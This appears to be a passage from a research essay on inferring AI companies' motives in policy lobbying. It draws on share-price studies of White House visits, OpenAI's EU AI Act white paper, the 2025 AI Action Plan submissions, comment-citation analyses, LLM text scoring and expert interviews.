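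Meeting records are good evidence of whom officials heard from but poor evidence of what any one company wanted, because "industry" includes firms that build frontier models, firms that only buy AI, and trade associations that speak for both. A subject line such as "artificial intelligence" could equally describe a warning about biological weapons or a request for an exemption. The Commission's 2025 rules also call for minutes, which could distinguish the two if officials write them candidly.

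## What access is worth to companies

Share prices around executives' visits to the Obama White House give some idea of what investors thought the access was worth, though the visitor logs don't show what was discussed. Brown and Huang (2017), in *All the President's Friends*, searched the logs from January 2009 to December 2015 for executives of companies in the S&P 1500, an index of large, medium and small US companies. They required an exact match of first name, last name and middle initial. If several people shared a name, they checked who else attended and what the official worked on, since a visitor to an economic adviser is more likely to be an executive than a pastor of the same name.

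The data include 2,286 meetings, counting follow-up visits. In a typical year, only about 11 percent of the companies had a visit. These were mostly large companies and made up about 40 percent of the sample's market value. Companies that had given more to Obama's campaigns or spent more on lobbying were more likely to get a meeting.

An abnormal return is the part of a share's return that doesn't come from movements in the overall market. Brown and Huang subtracted the US stock market's daily return from the company's and added up the differences from 10 trading days before the visit to 40 after it. If a company gained 5 percent over those 51 days while the market gained 4, its abnormal return would be about 1 percent.

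| Visits | Number | Average abnormal return over 51 days | Statistically distinguishable from zero? |
|---|---|---|---|
| All visits | 2,286 | 0.87% | Yes |
| To the president | 329 | 1.74% | Yes |
| To his top aides | 342 | 1.88% | Yes |
| To other officials | 1,615 | 0.47% | No |
| All visits, measured against the company's industry | 2,286 | 0.53% | Yes |
| Without follow-ups inside 12 months | 1,005 | 1.06% | Yes |
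| Cancelled visits | 24 | 0.46% | No |

Brown and Huang put the average visiting company's market value at $35.9 billion, so a gain of 0.87 percent comes to about $310 million. But their statistics imply that returns around individual visits had a standard deviation of about 12 percentage points, so the company probably did worse than the market in nearly half of the cases.

Multiplying the 0.87 percent average by the number of visits, or applying it to much larger companies, would also be a mistake because the results aren't believable. The 30 visits by Honeywell's chief executive would have been worth about a quarter of the company, and a single visit by the head of a $1 trillion AI developer would be worth almost $9 billion.

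In their published 2020 version, Brown and Huang counted 2,401 meetings and used a much shorter period, from one day before the visit to ten days after. The gain was 0.38 percent, or about $136 million for a company of the same size. It was 0.51 percent for companies that had given more to Obama's campaign than to his opponent's, and 0.27 percent for the rest. Prices also rose when the White House released the logs, about three months after the visits, especially if the press had not already covered the visits. This is probably their best evidence that investors value access itself, because companies didn't choose the release dates.

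### Contracts, regulation and the 2016 election

To find out where the value came from, Brown and Huang paired each visiting company with one that had not visited but was similar in size, industry, campaign contributions, lobbying and past contracts. From the year before the visit to the year after, federal contracts rose by 0.40 percent of sales at the visiting companies and fell by 0.34 percent at the others, so nearly half of the gap came from a decline at companies that had not visited. About two-thirds of the gap was in contracts that agencies awarded without full competition. At a typical profit margin of 12 percent, the extra business would be worth about $34 million to the average visitor, only 11 percent of the rise in its market value.

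The evidence of regulatory relief is weaker. Brown and Huang counted positive and negative words in news reports about regulators' dealings with each company. Compared with similar companies, visitors had a better balance of good and bad reports afterwards, but by less than a tenth of a standard deviation. One of the "positive" reports described a bank resolving an investigation by the Securities and Exchange Commission, which may not have involved any favour. Visitors also cut investment less when political uncertainty rose, perhaps because their executives had learned what the government was planning.

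Trump's victory in 2016 gave the researchers another test because it was a surprise. Prediction markets had put Hillary Clinton's chances at about 80 percent. In the three days after the result, shares of companies with access to Obama's White House lost about 0.8 percent relative to those of otherwise similar companies (0.7 percent in the published version), which suggests that investors valued that access.

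### Did the meetings cause the gains?

Good news about a company may lead to a White House visit, rather than result from it. Conversable Economist's *Corporate Benefits from White House Visits* (2017) suggests that the White House may tend to invite companies that are doing well because it wants to be associated with their success. Executives may also prefer to visit when they privately know that their company has good prospects. Measuring returns against the company's industry cuts the gain by almost 40 percent, either because the whole industry was already doing well or because competitors shared the benefits of the visit.

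Cancelled visits are a useful comparison because the executive planned to go and didn't, but Brown and Huang's result for them adds very little to the case that the meetings themselves mattered. They found no significant gain around the 24 cancelled visits and warned that the sample might be too small to detect one. The data are consistent with anything from a loss of more than 2 percent to a gain of more than 3 percent, a range that easily includes the 0.87 percent gain for visits that took place. The average for cancelled visits was also almost identical to the average for real meetings with less senior officials.

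Matching can't remove every difference between companies, because researchers can match only on what they can measure. Suppose two aerospace companies have the same size, lobbying budget and past contracts, but one has just designed a better aircraft. Its chief executive has more reason to visit the White House, and the company would probably win the next contract even without the visit.

The election test avoids the problem of timing, but companies close to Obama's White House might have expected to gain from Clinton's policies even if they never met her officials. *How CEO donations drive stock prices*, by Koch and Schiereck, studied the 2024 election using donations instead of meetings. Five days after the vote, companies whose chief executives leaned Republican had returned 3.5 percentage points more than those whose chief executives leaned Democratic. Political alignment can evidently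 move share prices a good deal without any meetings. But Schabus, in *Presidential Power and Shareholder Wealth*, found that companies with ties to Trump gained value around the 2016 election and lost value if they later became disconnected from his administration, which fits the view that access matters too.

The effect of a meeting on a company's share price can be hard to separate from the effect of policies announced around the same time. Bloomberg Government's *AI Lobbying Soars in Washington, Among Big Firms and Upstarts* (2025) describes technology executives meeting Trump at the White House on December 10, 2025. The next day he signed an order to thwart state regulation of AI. The companies' share prices over the following weeks would also reflect the order, which officials had almost certainly been working on before the executives arrived.

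The value of access also seems to depend on what a company has at stake. *Who Pays a Visit to Brussels?* (Biguri and Stahl, 2024) covers 1,410 meetings between companies and European commissioners from November 2014 to November 2019. US companies' shares gained almost 0.7 percent around their meetings, while EU companies' shares gained about 0.2 percent, which was not distinguishable from zero. US companies that had met a commissioner were also around 30 percent more likely than similar companies without meetings to get unconditional approval for a merger. Google had the most meetings, with 55, and Microsoft and Facebook had 30 each. Yet EU companies accounted for more than two-thirds of all meetings, so companies evidently seek access even when investors see little value in it.

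### Meetings about particular rules

The texts of regulations can sometimes show what officials did differently after a meeting, which share prices can't. *Influence and the Administrative Process* (Haeder and Yackee, 2015) used the White House Office of Management and Budget's (OMB) log of regulatory reviews to study 1,526 final rules reviewed between January 2005 and June 2011. It found that outside groups had lobbied OMB on only 126 of them. For those rules, it used software to measure how much the wording changed during the review, ignoring minor changes in punctuation, formatting and order. The average change was 18 percent and the median 11 percent.

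Haeder and Yackee first modelled which rules drew lobbying, because those rules probably differ from the rest. They then modelled how the amount and kind of lobbying related to changes in the text. Each additional group that lobbied was associated with 0.6 percentage points more change, and each meeting attended only by industry groups was associated with 2.3 points more.

They found no significant effect for meetings attended only by public interest groups, but their estimate for those meetings was larger, at about 5 points each, and too imprecise to rule out either no effect or a big one. There were probably few such meetings. Center for Progressive Reform's *New Research Affirms That Corporate Interest Lobbying at OIRA Holds Sway* describes an earlier count in which 65 percent of participants in OMB's meetings represented regulated industry and 12 percent represented public interest groups.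 Industry turned up far more often, but the data don't show that OMB was less willing to listen to public interest groups.

The software also measured how much a rule changed, not whom the change helped. Haeder and Yackee give one example in which a group clearly got a change it wanted. The group, which was lobbying on a drug regulation, asked for a delay for a common asthma medicine, and the final rule allowed an extra year. But a controversial rule is likely to attract both more lobbyists and more editing, and Haeder and Yackee acknowledge that the association between lobbying and rule changes may not be causal.

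*Meetings, Comments, and the Distributive Politics of Rulemaking* (Libgober, 2020) measured share prices over minutes and hours instead of weeks, which leaves much less time for unrelated news to affect them. Libgober studied the Federal Reserve, whose staff had to log every meeting about the rules they wrote under the Dodd-Frank Act, the financial reform law of 2010. He found the exact time the Fed announced each of 52 proposed and 37 final rules. He then compared companies that had met with Fed staff before a rule was proposed to their most similar competitors that had not, matching them on market value, political spending, analyst coverage and the number of lawyers among their directors and managers.

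Half an hour after a proposal came out, the shares of companies that had met with staff were about half a standard deviation above their normal level. They stayed about a quarter of a standard deviation ahead of their closest competitors for the next few hours, a lead worth between $1.5 billion and $5 billion in total.

Companies that sent written comments did no better after the final rule than their closest competitors, although they did somewhat better than competitors in general. An earlier paper, *Lobbying with Lawyers*, estimated that banks that took part in the Fed's rulemaking gained $7 billion in excess returns compared with banks that didn't. The apparent value of commenting therefore depends heavily on which companies the commenters are compared with.

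Libgober argues that early meetings are valuable because companies can reach the people writing a rule while those people still have choices to make. When the Fed had to regulate debit card fees, its staff settled on a price cap early. Several governors were uneasy about it, and the proposal drew 11,000 comments, but the final rule kept the cap and only raised it from 12 cents to about 21. Three staff members leading the work had attended more than half of the meetings with outside groups during drafting, while Ben Bernanke, the Fed's chairman, had attended one.

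If AI policy works the same way, a company may gain more from its engineers talking to the officials who design a testing process than from its chief executive having lunch with the president. The most valuable meetings of 2026 may have been the ones about the testing rules in the weeks after Trump's June order.

Libgober is careful not to call his results a causal estimate. Companies that stayed away must have had reasons, and those reasons might also have affected their share prices. Comparing them with companies that attended could also understate what the meetings achieved. If PayPal persuades the Fed to exempt businesses like its own, a competitor that never attended a meeting benefits too.

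### The missing study of AI companies

Searches found no study since 2025 that applies these methods to AI companies' meetings. The closest work looks at other events. *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (2026) relates share returns to news about AI policy, including executive orders and companies' voluntary safety commitments. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) examines 29 releases of frontier models. From the release to five trading days later, the shares most exposed to AI beat the least exposed by 1.7 percent, or 0.9 percent after standard adjustments.

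Those releases would make it hard to repeat Brown and Huang's study with AI companies. With 29 in about two years, a 51-day period would usually contain at least one, and a single release could move share prices by as much as the effect they found for a visit. The data are also poor, because OpenAI and Anthropic had no publicly traded shares in the years the Biden logs cover, and Trump's logs are closed.

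### From benefit to motive

Despite the weaknesses of individual studies, access is probably worth something to many companies. *Politics and Finance* (2025), a survey of the research, concludes that political ties generally create substantial value for shareholders. This value gives a company a reason to seek meetings whether or not it has anything to say about safety. The more valuable the access, the more likely a company with strategic motives is to seek it, which keeps the likelihood ratio for seeking a meeting close to 1.

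*Mitigating Policy Uncertainty* (Buzard, Canen and Saiegh, 2025) finds that the returns to lobbying are very uneven across companies and diminish quickly, so few companies expect to gain enough to invest in it. A frontier developer is surely one of those few, since officials can delay the release of its next product or become customers for those it already sells.

A company that cares about safety would receive the same benefits. Amodei's meeting about Mythos surely helped Anthropic by reopening contact with the White House, and it would have helped just as much if he had gone only to warn officials about the model. We could infer his aim from the benefit only if we had some reason to think he would have stayed away without it.

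Brown and Huang could not tell whether companies gained by extracting favours or by giving officials useful information. Knowing this would not settle the question of motive, because a company can give honest information for profit, and one that sincerely cares about safety can still accept a favour. Better evidence would be an AI company whose shares reliably fell after its meetings with officials on safety and whose executives kept attending anyway. Even then, the share price would reflect only what investors expected from the meetings, and the executives might have expected something else.

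## What companies ask for in writing

AI companies make requests of officials in letters, position papers and public comments. Anyone who obtains these documents can compare them with what the company tells the public.

Comparing a company's public statements with its papers to officials works only issue by issue, because almost every AI company says it supports regulation of some kind. A researcher collects the company's speeches, testimony and blog posts, along with its papers to officials. The researcher then divides both sets into specific issues, such as licensing, testing before release, or state law, and pairs statements from about the same date. Each statement is scored, say from −2 for opposing any binding rule to +2 for supporting one with penalties. If a chief executive calls for compulsory licences (+2) in the same month that the company's lobbyists ask for voluntary standards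 (−1), the gap is 3.

A document that doesn't mention a policy should get no score on it, since a letter about computer chips that leaves out licensing doesn't oppose licensing. It also helps if the scorers don't know which company wrote each document. A large gap between a company's positions in different settings favours the strategy explanation, but a gap of zero is less informative, because a company that opposes rules everywhere would also have no gap.

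### OpenAI's papers on the EU AI Act

The best documented early case comes from Brussels. For *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*, a Time magazine investigation, Perrigo (2023) used freedom of information requests to obtain the European Commission's records of its dealings with OpenAI. Three OpenAI employees first met Commission officials in June 2022. According to the official record, they worried that the draft AI Act would treat general-purpose systems as "high-risk", a category with strict duties on transparency, traceability and human oversight. In September the company sent officials a seven-page white paper with more specific requests.

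| What OpenAI asked for in 2022 | What the European Parliament approved in June 2023 |
|---|---|
| Don't treat general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 as high-risk by default | Parliament left out earlier wording to that effect and gave "foundation models" a shorter list of duties |
| Drop an amendment that would make a system high-risk if its output could pass for human work | The amendment does not appear |
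| Exempt minor uses in hiring and education, such as drafting job descriptions or exam questions | A new exemption covers systems that merely assist human decisions |
| Let developers update systems quickly for safety reasons without a new official assessment | Perrigo does not report the outcome |

In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told the US Congress that he wanted an agency that could grant and revoke licences for the most powerful AI systems. He then toured world capitals, calling for global regulation. Perrigo contrasts these appeals with the white paper, but OpenAI wrote the paper eight months before the testimony and two months before it released ChatGPT. A strict comparison would need Altman's public statements from 2022.

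The gap in 2023 was also narrower than the headline suggests, because Altman criticised the Act openly. In May he told reporters in London that he had "a lot" of criticisms and that OpenAI might leave Europe if it could not comply, though he soon withdrew the warning.

OpenAI told Time that European policymakers had asked for the 2022 overview, that the Act had changed a great deal since, and that the company still supported the EU's goals. If policymakers did ask, the paper's existence is weak evidence of how eager OpenAI was to lobby, but the company still chose what to put in it.

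Sarah Chander of the campaign group European Digital Rights, which reviewed the paper for Time, concluded that "they got what they asked for." That is true of at least two of the requests and largely true of the third. But Microsoft and Google had also lobbied to move the heaviest duties from the makers of general-purpose systems to the companies that apply them to risky uses. Members of Parliament may have agreed with all three companies, or they may have agreed with none of them and acted for their own reasons.

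The three matches are only weak evidence that OpenAI influenced Parliament. Suppose, for illustration, that Parliament would have made each change with probability 0.7 if it had never heard from OpenAI, and 0.9 if it was following OpenAI's advice. Three matches would then favour influence by only about two to one, and by less if the changes came as a package. Successive dated drafts, or a negotiator's notes on why a clause disappeared, would be better evidence.

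OpenAI did not escape regulation either. Time calls the June 2023 text final, but negotiations continued, and the Act entered into force in August 2024. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes the separate rules for general-purpose models that lawmakers added during the legislative process, with extra duties for models that pose systemic risk. OpenAI told Time that it had supported making foundation models a separate category.

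Someone can sincerely want AI regulated and still oppose a particular rule. Altman proposed licences for the most powerful systems, and GPT-3 was fairly weak even by 2023 standards. A person who feared future systems could reasonably think that Europe was about to focus on the wrong systems. In the white paper, OpenAI also accepted one binding duty, the Act's requirement to label AI-generated content, and argued that it made the amendment on human-like output unnecessary.

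Daniel Leufer of Access Now, a digital rights group, criticized OpenAI for resisting proposals to make its safety measures a legal minimum, even though it described them at length and called them "industry-leading". A company that already takes a precaution would lose little from a law that requires it, and its less careful rivals would have to adopt it too. A law can freeze a practice that engineers expect to improve, which is presumably why OpenAI wanted freedom to make quick updates, but the company could have proposed a flexible duty in place of the rigid one. A Commission source told Perrigo that at the June 2022 meeting, OpenAI "did not tell us what good regulation should look like."

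Objecting to the high-risk label is weak evidence of motive, since a company afraid of AI's risks and a greedy one would both have objected. The failure to suggest a strong alternative is somewhat stronger evidence that the motive was strategic.

### Requests for Trump's AI Action Plan

In February 2025 the White House asked the public what its AI Action Plan should contain. All the large developers answered the same questions within weeks of each other, so their replies are unusually easy to compare. The government received more than 8,000 submissions, according to *How Tech and Civil Society Are Nudging Trump on AI Policy* (Lima-Strong, 2025). *American AI companies have very different ideas about regulation* (Meyer, 2025) compares four of the companies. Meta gave its submission to the newsletter Platformer, and Microsoft at first published only a blog post by Brad Smith about chip exports,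 so the table covers less of what those two wanted.

| Company | Binding duties on developers or their suppliers | Override state AI laws? | Commercial benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | None on safety; voluntary cooperation with government | Yes, including laws on the security of frontier models | Use of copyrighted training data; public finance for data centres; faster contracts |
| Anthropic | Compulsory testing if evidence shows critical national security risks | No request | More electricity; faster government purchasing; tighter chip controls on China |
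| Google | None on frontier safety; rules for particular uses where necessary | Yes, for frontier models | Use of public data; lighter chip rules; purchasing rules that favour competition in cloud services |
| Meta | None reported | Not reported | No export controls on open models; use of copyrighted training data |
| Microsoft | Government certification of data centres abroad that use the best chips | Not addressed in Smith's post | More countries that can buy unlimited chips |

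The commercial requests closely follow each company's business. Meta, which gives its models away, spent most of its submission defending open models, according to Platformer's *America crafts an AI action plan*. Google complains in its *Response to the National Science Foundation's and Office of Science & Technology* (2025) that Biden's rule on chip exports put "disproportionate burdens" on American cloud providers, which include Google. It also asks the government to consider action against anticompetitive licensing and bundling by "legacy" suppliers, which probably means Microsoft. Smith wanted better enforcement of the rule that only certified data centres could use the most advanced chips. This would keep chips from China and would be hardest on the small data centre operators that compete with Microsoft.

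Every business would make requests like these, so they are almost no help in judging whether a company also cares about safety. The requests in the first two columns, on binding duties and state law, are more useful.

OpenAI (2025) proposed a "purely voluntary" partnership in which the government could test models and share classified information about threats. In return, participating companies would get a smoother path to government contracts and protection from state laws on frontier model security. Its example of such a law was SB 1047, which California's governor had already vetoed. OpenAI counted 781 state AI bills that year and acknowledged in a footnote that only Congress could override them.

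OpenAI also asked for tax credits, loans and government purchase guarantees for AI infrastructure. It wanted faster security approval for AI tools, and suggested as one possible criterion that the supplier's own model rank in the top 20 on a recognised test, a standard OpenAI could easily meet but most startups could not. The clearest new obligation it suggested for AI companies was to supply computing power to public universities.

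This was far from the licensing agency that Altman had requested in 2023. If OpenAI had changed its position because of evidence about danger, it should have come to think AI was less powerful or easier to control. But it wrote in the same document that the industry is approaching artificial general intelligence and that models are catching up with people at an increasing rate. The change fits the company's commercial position better. It also fits the arrival of a new president, since Trump had cancelled Biden's order on AI within days of taking office and a request for licences would have failed. A company concerned about safety might have settled for voluntary testing for that political reason, but it would have had much less reason to ask for protection from state safety laws as well.

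Google used stronger language, writing that policymakers had for too long "paid disproportionate attention to the risks" of AI. It also argued, in a passage quoted by Platformer, that developers should not "bear responsibility for misuse by customers or end users." Yet Demis Hassabis, who runs Google's AI lab, had signed a public statement in May 2023 that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The two positions are nearly two years apart and come from different people, so the difference may reflect who writes Google's policy papers more than whether Hassabis meant what he signed.

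Anthropic (2025) was the only one of the five to mention compulsory safety testing of its own models. It wrote that developers "like Anthropic should be required" to test for critical national security risks if evidence of such risks emerged, and that the government first needed the capacity to gather this evidence. It asked the administration to preserve the AI Safety Institute, the Commerce Department's testing body, whose future was in doubt. It also reported "concerning improvements" in the ability of its newest model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to help with parts of biological weapons development.

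This is some evidence of concern, but not much. Anthropic had already published the finding about Claude, so it risked little by repeating it to officials. The proposed duty was conditional and the administration was very unlikely to impose it, so Anthropic risked almost nothing by asking for it. Chip controls would have slowed Anthropic's Chinese competitors at the expense of Nvidia, and Anthropic doesn't sell chips. But a company that only wanted contracts from this White House could have left testing out, as Anthropic's competitors nearly did.

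The government invited the submissions with the stated aim of preventing "unnecessarily burdensome requirements", so they probably understate any support the companies had for regulation.

When the plan came out in July 2025, Anthropic's *Thoughts on America’s AI Action Plan* said that many of its recommendations reflected the company's submission. That may be right, but OpenAI and Google had also asked for faster energy permits and more government use of AI, so they could have said the same. A company can also benefit from a policy without asking for it. Bloomberg Law's *Trump’s AI Plan Urges Lighter Touch by FTC in Win for Microsoft* (2025) reports that Microsoft stood to gain from the plan's instruction to the Federal Trade Commission to show restraint in AI investigations, but this is not evidence that Microsoft requested the instruction.

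### Positions on named laws, up to late 2026

It is harder for a company to be vague in a letter about a specific bill. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047. OpenAI argued in an August 2024 letter that the federal government, not the states, should handle the risks of frontier models. Anthropic told the governor that same month that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

That argument is reasonable, and many people with no stake in OpenAI agree with it. But a company that opposed a state law because it wanted a national one should then ask for a national one. Seven months later, OpenAI instead asked the federal government for a voluntary arrangement that would block state laws. Neither document shows much alone, but a wish to avoid binding rules explains the two together much better than a preference for federal ones does.

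The companies' positions were closer on SB 53, which Anthropic endorsed. OpenAI wrote to the governor in August 2025 suggesting that California treat a developer as compliant if it had a testing agreement with the federal government or followed the EU's code of practice. This would have spared companies from proving the same thing twice. It could also have let a voluntary agreement replace a legal duty, depending on how strict the agreement was.

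The EU code is also voluntary, but it explains how developers of general-purpose models can meet their legal duties under the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed it in 2025. Meta refused, saying that it created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Signing is weak evidence of concern because the companies had to comply with the Act anyway, and the code gave them a recognised way to do it. Meta's refusal is slightly better evidence of reluctance, though Meta still had to comply with the Act.

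The rules that OpenAI worried about in 2022 have still not taken effect. In June 2026 the EU postponed the duties for high-risk systems until December 2027 for some types and August 2028 for others, as Gardhouse and colleagues note.

In June 2026 OpenAI asked for more federal testing and oversight. This was closer to its position in 2023 than in 2025, although still a long way from asking for licences. Meta reportedly opposed a voluntary review but later drafted an industry accord. Microsoft complained that the government's rules were incomplete and unpublished.

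Anthropic's positions are the hardest to reconcile. It campaigned for stronger state laws while its staff drafted federal text that would have broadly overridden state laws, a request it did not make in its 2025 submission. A company that wanted to escape state laws probably wouldn't campaign to strengthen them, unless it hoped that more strict state laws would push Congress to pass a single national law. A company concerned about safety might have the same plan, so the best evidence of Anthropic's motive is how strict the proposed federal duties were.

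### How much evidence companies supply

A close reading of five companies' letters can't show whether they are typical. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examines comments on AI from all kinds of organisations to test "information capture", the theory that well-resourced companies gain control of regulation by submitting more technical material than officials or rival groups can handle.

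They found 40 federal dockets (the public files for a proposed rule or a request for information) that were strongly related to AI and had led to some government response. These dockets drew 13,698 comments. Removing comments shorter than two pages cut 10,452, mostly from individuals, and removing duplicates, unreadable files and supplementary attachments left 2,664.

A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then extracted citations from each comment, using separate instructions for links, footnotes and reference lists. To check its accuracy, the researchers marked up 101 documents by hand. The model found between 81 and 90 percent of the citations and citing sentences they had marked, and about four-fifths of what it extracted was correct. Software sorted each source into research, law, government material or websites. For 2,714 difficult cases, a second model searched the web, and the researchers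 coded about half of these themselves because the model's confidence was too low.

Businesses cited fewer sources than any other kind of organisation, though more than individuals did. In a comment of typical length, a business cited about four sources, a trade association between six and seven, and a university or civil society group between nine and ten. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate of businesses, which mostly cited websites.

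Industry uses little evidence in its public comments, whereas we would expect heavy use if companies were overwhelming regulators with technical evidence this way. Tran and colleagues conclude that comments alone are not a means of information capture. They also point out that industry's light use of evidence is hard to reconcile with its calls for "evidence-based policymaking".

The result complicates the theory but doesn't refute it. The comparison holds length constant, but an official with a deadline has to read all the comments, and businesses sent more of them (709) than any other group. Citations are also a poor measure of technical information, because a developer's unpublished test results could be the most technical material in a docket and cite nothing. The researchers had good reason to exclude supplementary attachments, which were mostly duplicates or other people's work, but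 they probably excluded some technical reports as well. "Business" also includes any company that commented on AI, not only those that build frontier models.

Companies may leave the citations to their trade associations, which cited legal sources at more than three times the rate of individual businesses. A company also has less need to write down evidence that it can explain to officials in person.

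Self-citation might be a better sign of an attempt to control what officials know, but businesses were no more likely than other groups to do it. About half of business comments cited the company's own material. Of the 38 organisations that accounted for 55 percent of all self-citations, 13 were civil society groups and ten were businesses. Among the works that universities cited, 40 percent were their own, against 16 percent for businesses, so Tran and colleagues' figures don't support their remark that businesses most often refer to their own research. Businesses did differ in what they cited, since nearly two-thirds of their citations to their own research were to papers that had not yet been peer reviewed.

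Companies' motives are hard to infer from their written submissions. In Anthropic's Action Plan submission, for example, five of the seven footnotes lead to Anthropic's own publications. A company trying to control the evidence would cite itself this way, but so would a company that had run the only tests of its own model.

### What a text score measures

Researchers with thousands of comments to read increasingly use language models to score them for attitudes such as concern about safety. Batzdorfer and Santagiustina (2026), in *Reproducibility is not construct validity*, tested whether such scores measure the attitudes they are meant to measure. They used the European Commission's 2020 and 2021 consultation on AI regulation, in which 348 participants both submitted free text and answered survey questions about their concerns.

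A language model read each text five times and scored it from 0 to 5 for concern about safety, concern about rights, and interest in explainable AI. Its scores were almost identical each time, with agreement above 0.99 on a scale where 1 is perfect. But they barely matched the same participants' survey answers. The correlation was 0.18 for rights, 0.10 for explainability and 0.03 for safety, which is indistinguishable from no relationship.

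Part of the explanation is that the two instruments measured different things. The model judged whether a text discussed safety risks, whereas survey participants reported how worried they were. Nearly everyone who mentions safety in a consultation expresses concern about it, so we can't use the texts to tell the mildly worried from the very worried. Even if the model's labels are consistent, they don't measure how worried someone is.

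The mismatch also varied by type of participant. Batzdorfer and Santagiustina put both measures on a common scale and subtracted the survey score from the text score. Business associations had the largest positive gap, at 1.0, while public authorities had a gap of −0.7. Compared with other participants, then, business associations expressed much more concern in their texts than in their survey answers.

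This doesn't prove that industry exaggerates its worries in public, and Batzdorfer and Santagiustina explicitly decline to read it that way. Associations may write longer texts that cover more subjects, or follow different conventions. The scores are relative to the other participants, so they can't show that anyone exaggerated in absolute terms. The survey answers also went to the Commission, so they aren't reliable evidence of private beliefs. The data cover 38 associations, not individual companies, and predate ChatGPT.

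The Action Plan submissions would also mislead a text scorer, because a company can describe safety risks without using the word "safety". Platformer counted the word once in Google's submission, once in OpenAI's (which actually has it at least three times) and never in Meta's, and found it in Anthropic's only in connection with the AI Safety Institute. Vice President Vance had recently dismissed "hand-wringing about safety", and Anthropic presented safety risks as matters of national security. Platformer's writer, who discloses that his boyfriend works at Anthropic, compared this to hiding a dog's pill in peanut butter.

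A model searching for mentions of safety would rate Anthropic's submission about as low as OpenAI's and miss Anthropic's request for compulsory testing. If it searched for mentions of danger instead, it would give OpenAI a high score for its warnings about China, though OpenAI uses most of them to support requests for lighter regulation.

Scoring what companies request would work better than scoring their tone. For each request, a researcher can record who would have to do what, whether there would be a penalty, and which companies would bear the cost. On that basis, the Anthropic and OpenAI submissions look very different. But the scores would still reflect what a company's staff wrote, which may differ from what its leaders want.

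## Expert interviews and coded cases of industry influence

Companies shape AI policy in ways that don't appear in letters or filings. For example, an executive may charm a senator over dinner, or a company may run a workshop that persuades congressional staff to worry about one risk and not another. Researchers have studied this influence by interviewing people who observe it closely and by collecting cases from the press.

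### What the experts said

Wei, Ezell and colleagues conducted 17 anonymous interviews with AI policy experts, including one group interview, in January and February 2024 for *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* They found the experts through published lists, web searches and referrals, and tried to include a range of political and professional backgrounds. One interview was with a current congressional staffer, one with a former staffer, five with researchers, six with people at American think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation, and four with people at European think tanks.

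The researchers did not approach anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose AI. Outsiders can criticise the companies more freely, but they have to guess what people inside are thinking.

Wei and colleagues showed each interviewee a list of ways industry can influence policymakers, then asked what was missing and which mattered most in AI policy at the time.

| Channel | Interviews | Examples the experts gave |
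|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Telling officials that regulation would lose an arms race with China; hosting workshops on which risks matter |
| Advocacy | 13 | Private meetings, dinners, briefings |
| Academic capture | 10 | Funding university labs that also depend on companies for computing power |
| Information management | 9 | Publishing less about GPT-4 than about earlier models |
| Status | 7 | Politicians wanting to be close to "the cool tech CEO" |
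| Media capture | 7 | Sponsored articles, jointly hosted events |

The numbers measure how many interviews had experts who treated a channel as important, not how much policy it changed. The list probably prompted some answers, but it doesn't explain why experts picked some items much more often than others. Information overload, which means giving officials more material than they can assess, came up in only one interview. That fits Tran and colleagues' finding that businesses cited little evidence in public comments.

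The experts also rely on the same press coverage. Two of them independently brought up Cédric O, a former senior French official who co-founded the AI developer Mistral and then lobbied for an exemption in the EU's AI Act. The press had covered the case, so two mentions of it are hardly better evidence than one. Similarly, when Wei and colleagues write that many companies support regulation less in private than in public, they cite two press reports, one of which is almost certainly Time's investigation of OpenAI's white paper. Anyone who has already counted the white paper as evidence shouldn't count it again.

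Most of the experts worried that industry influence would produce weak regulation or none. They mentioned exemptions for particular companies, self-regulation, and rules that move duties from the developers of general-purpose models to the businesses that use them. Some also worried that regulation would overemphasise some goals and neglect others. Such an imbalance would be hard to diagnose because the interviewees named 14 different goals for AI regulation, and only preventing harm, which came up in 15 interviews, was widely shared. Most did not think that industry had already captured US policy.

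The experts were much less worried about companies seeking strict rules to keep out competitors, which is what Sacks accuses Anthropic of doing. Only three discussed effects on competition, and two doubted that companies were using regulation this way. One thought that developers had no reason to yet, because they had not turned their products into successful businesses. That was reasonable in early 2024 but no longer holds, because OpenAI and Anthropic now take in tens of billions of dollars a year. The other argued that regulatory barriers hardly matter when training a model costs a billion dollars. This is a better argument, but it applies only to rivals who train frontier models from scratch. A startup that adapts an existing open model spends far less, so a fixed compliance cost could still hurt it.

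Wei and colleagues also report experts' conflicting views on why a company might ask for regulation. A policy analyst thought that some companies could sincerely want to protect public health and safety. A think tank leader agreed that some support is genuine but warned that others with more selfish goals can co-opt it. Grantmakers at a foundation suggested that a company may back a rule because it would forbid something unpopular that its competitors are doing. The former congressional staffer said that large companies may want the law to require what they already do, so that they spend little and their competitors have to catch up.

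All of these people followed AI policy professionally, yet they disagreed about why a company would ask for regulation. The staffer's explanation is the easiest to test. If it is right, a company should lose interest in a rule once it requires more than the company already does.

The experts' claims about effects were better supported than their claims about motives. Companies sometimes fund positions for technical specialists in government. The former staffer had found, from working in Congress, that technical expertise in congressional offices sometimes makes the most extreme forms of regulation less likely. Another expert suggested that companies want competent staff in Congress because badly designed rules are bad for business, which is plausible but only an outsider's guess.

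### Coding the news

*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) looked for industry influence in 100 news articles instead of asking experts. Seven people in the researchers' circle had met weekly for more than ten months to discuss press reports. Drawing on those discussions and earlier research, including work on the tobacco, drug and oil industries, the team listed 27 "mechanisms" of capture. These cover direct influence on policy, conflicts of interest, pressure on other companies, evasion of the law, and attempts to shape research or public debate.

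To find 75 of the 100 articles in the sample, the researchers searched for news around the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France and the last negotiations over the EU's AI Act. They began with 24,629 search results, kept only Reuters stories with relevant titles, and sampled from the 181 that remained after a manual check. They chose the other 25 at random from 100 articles that researchers had shared in a private forum. The University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight* describes all 100 sampled articles as coverage of the events, which is wrong for the 25 from the forum.

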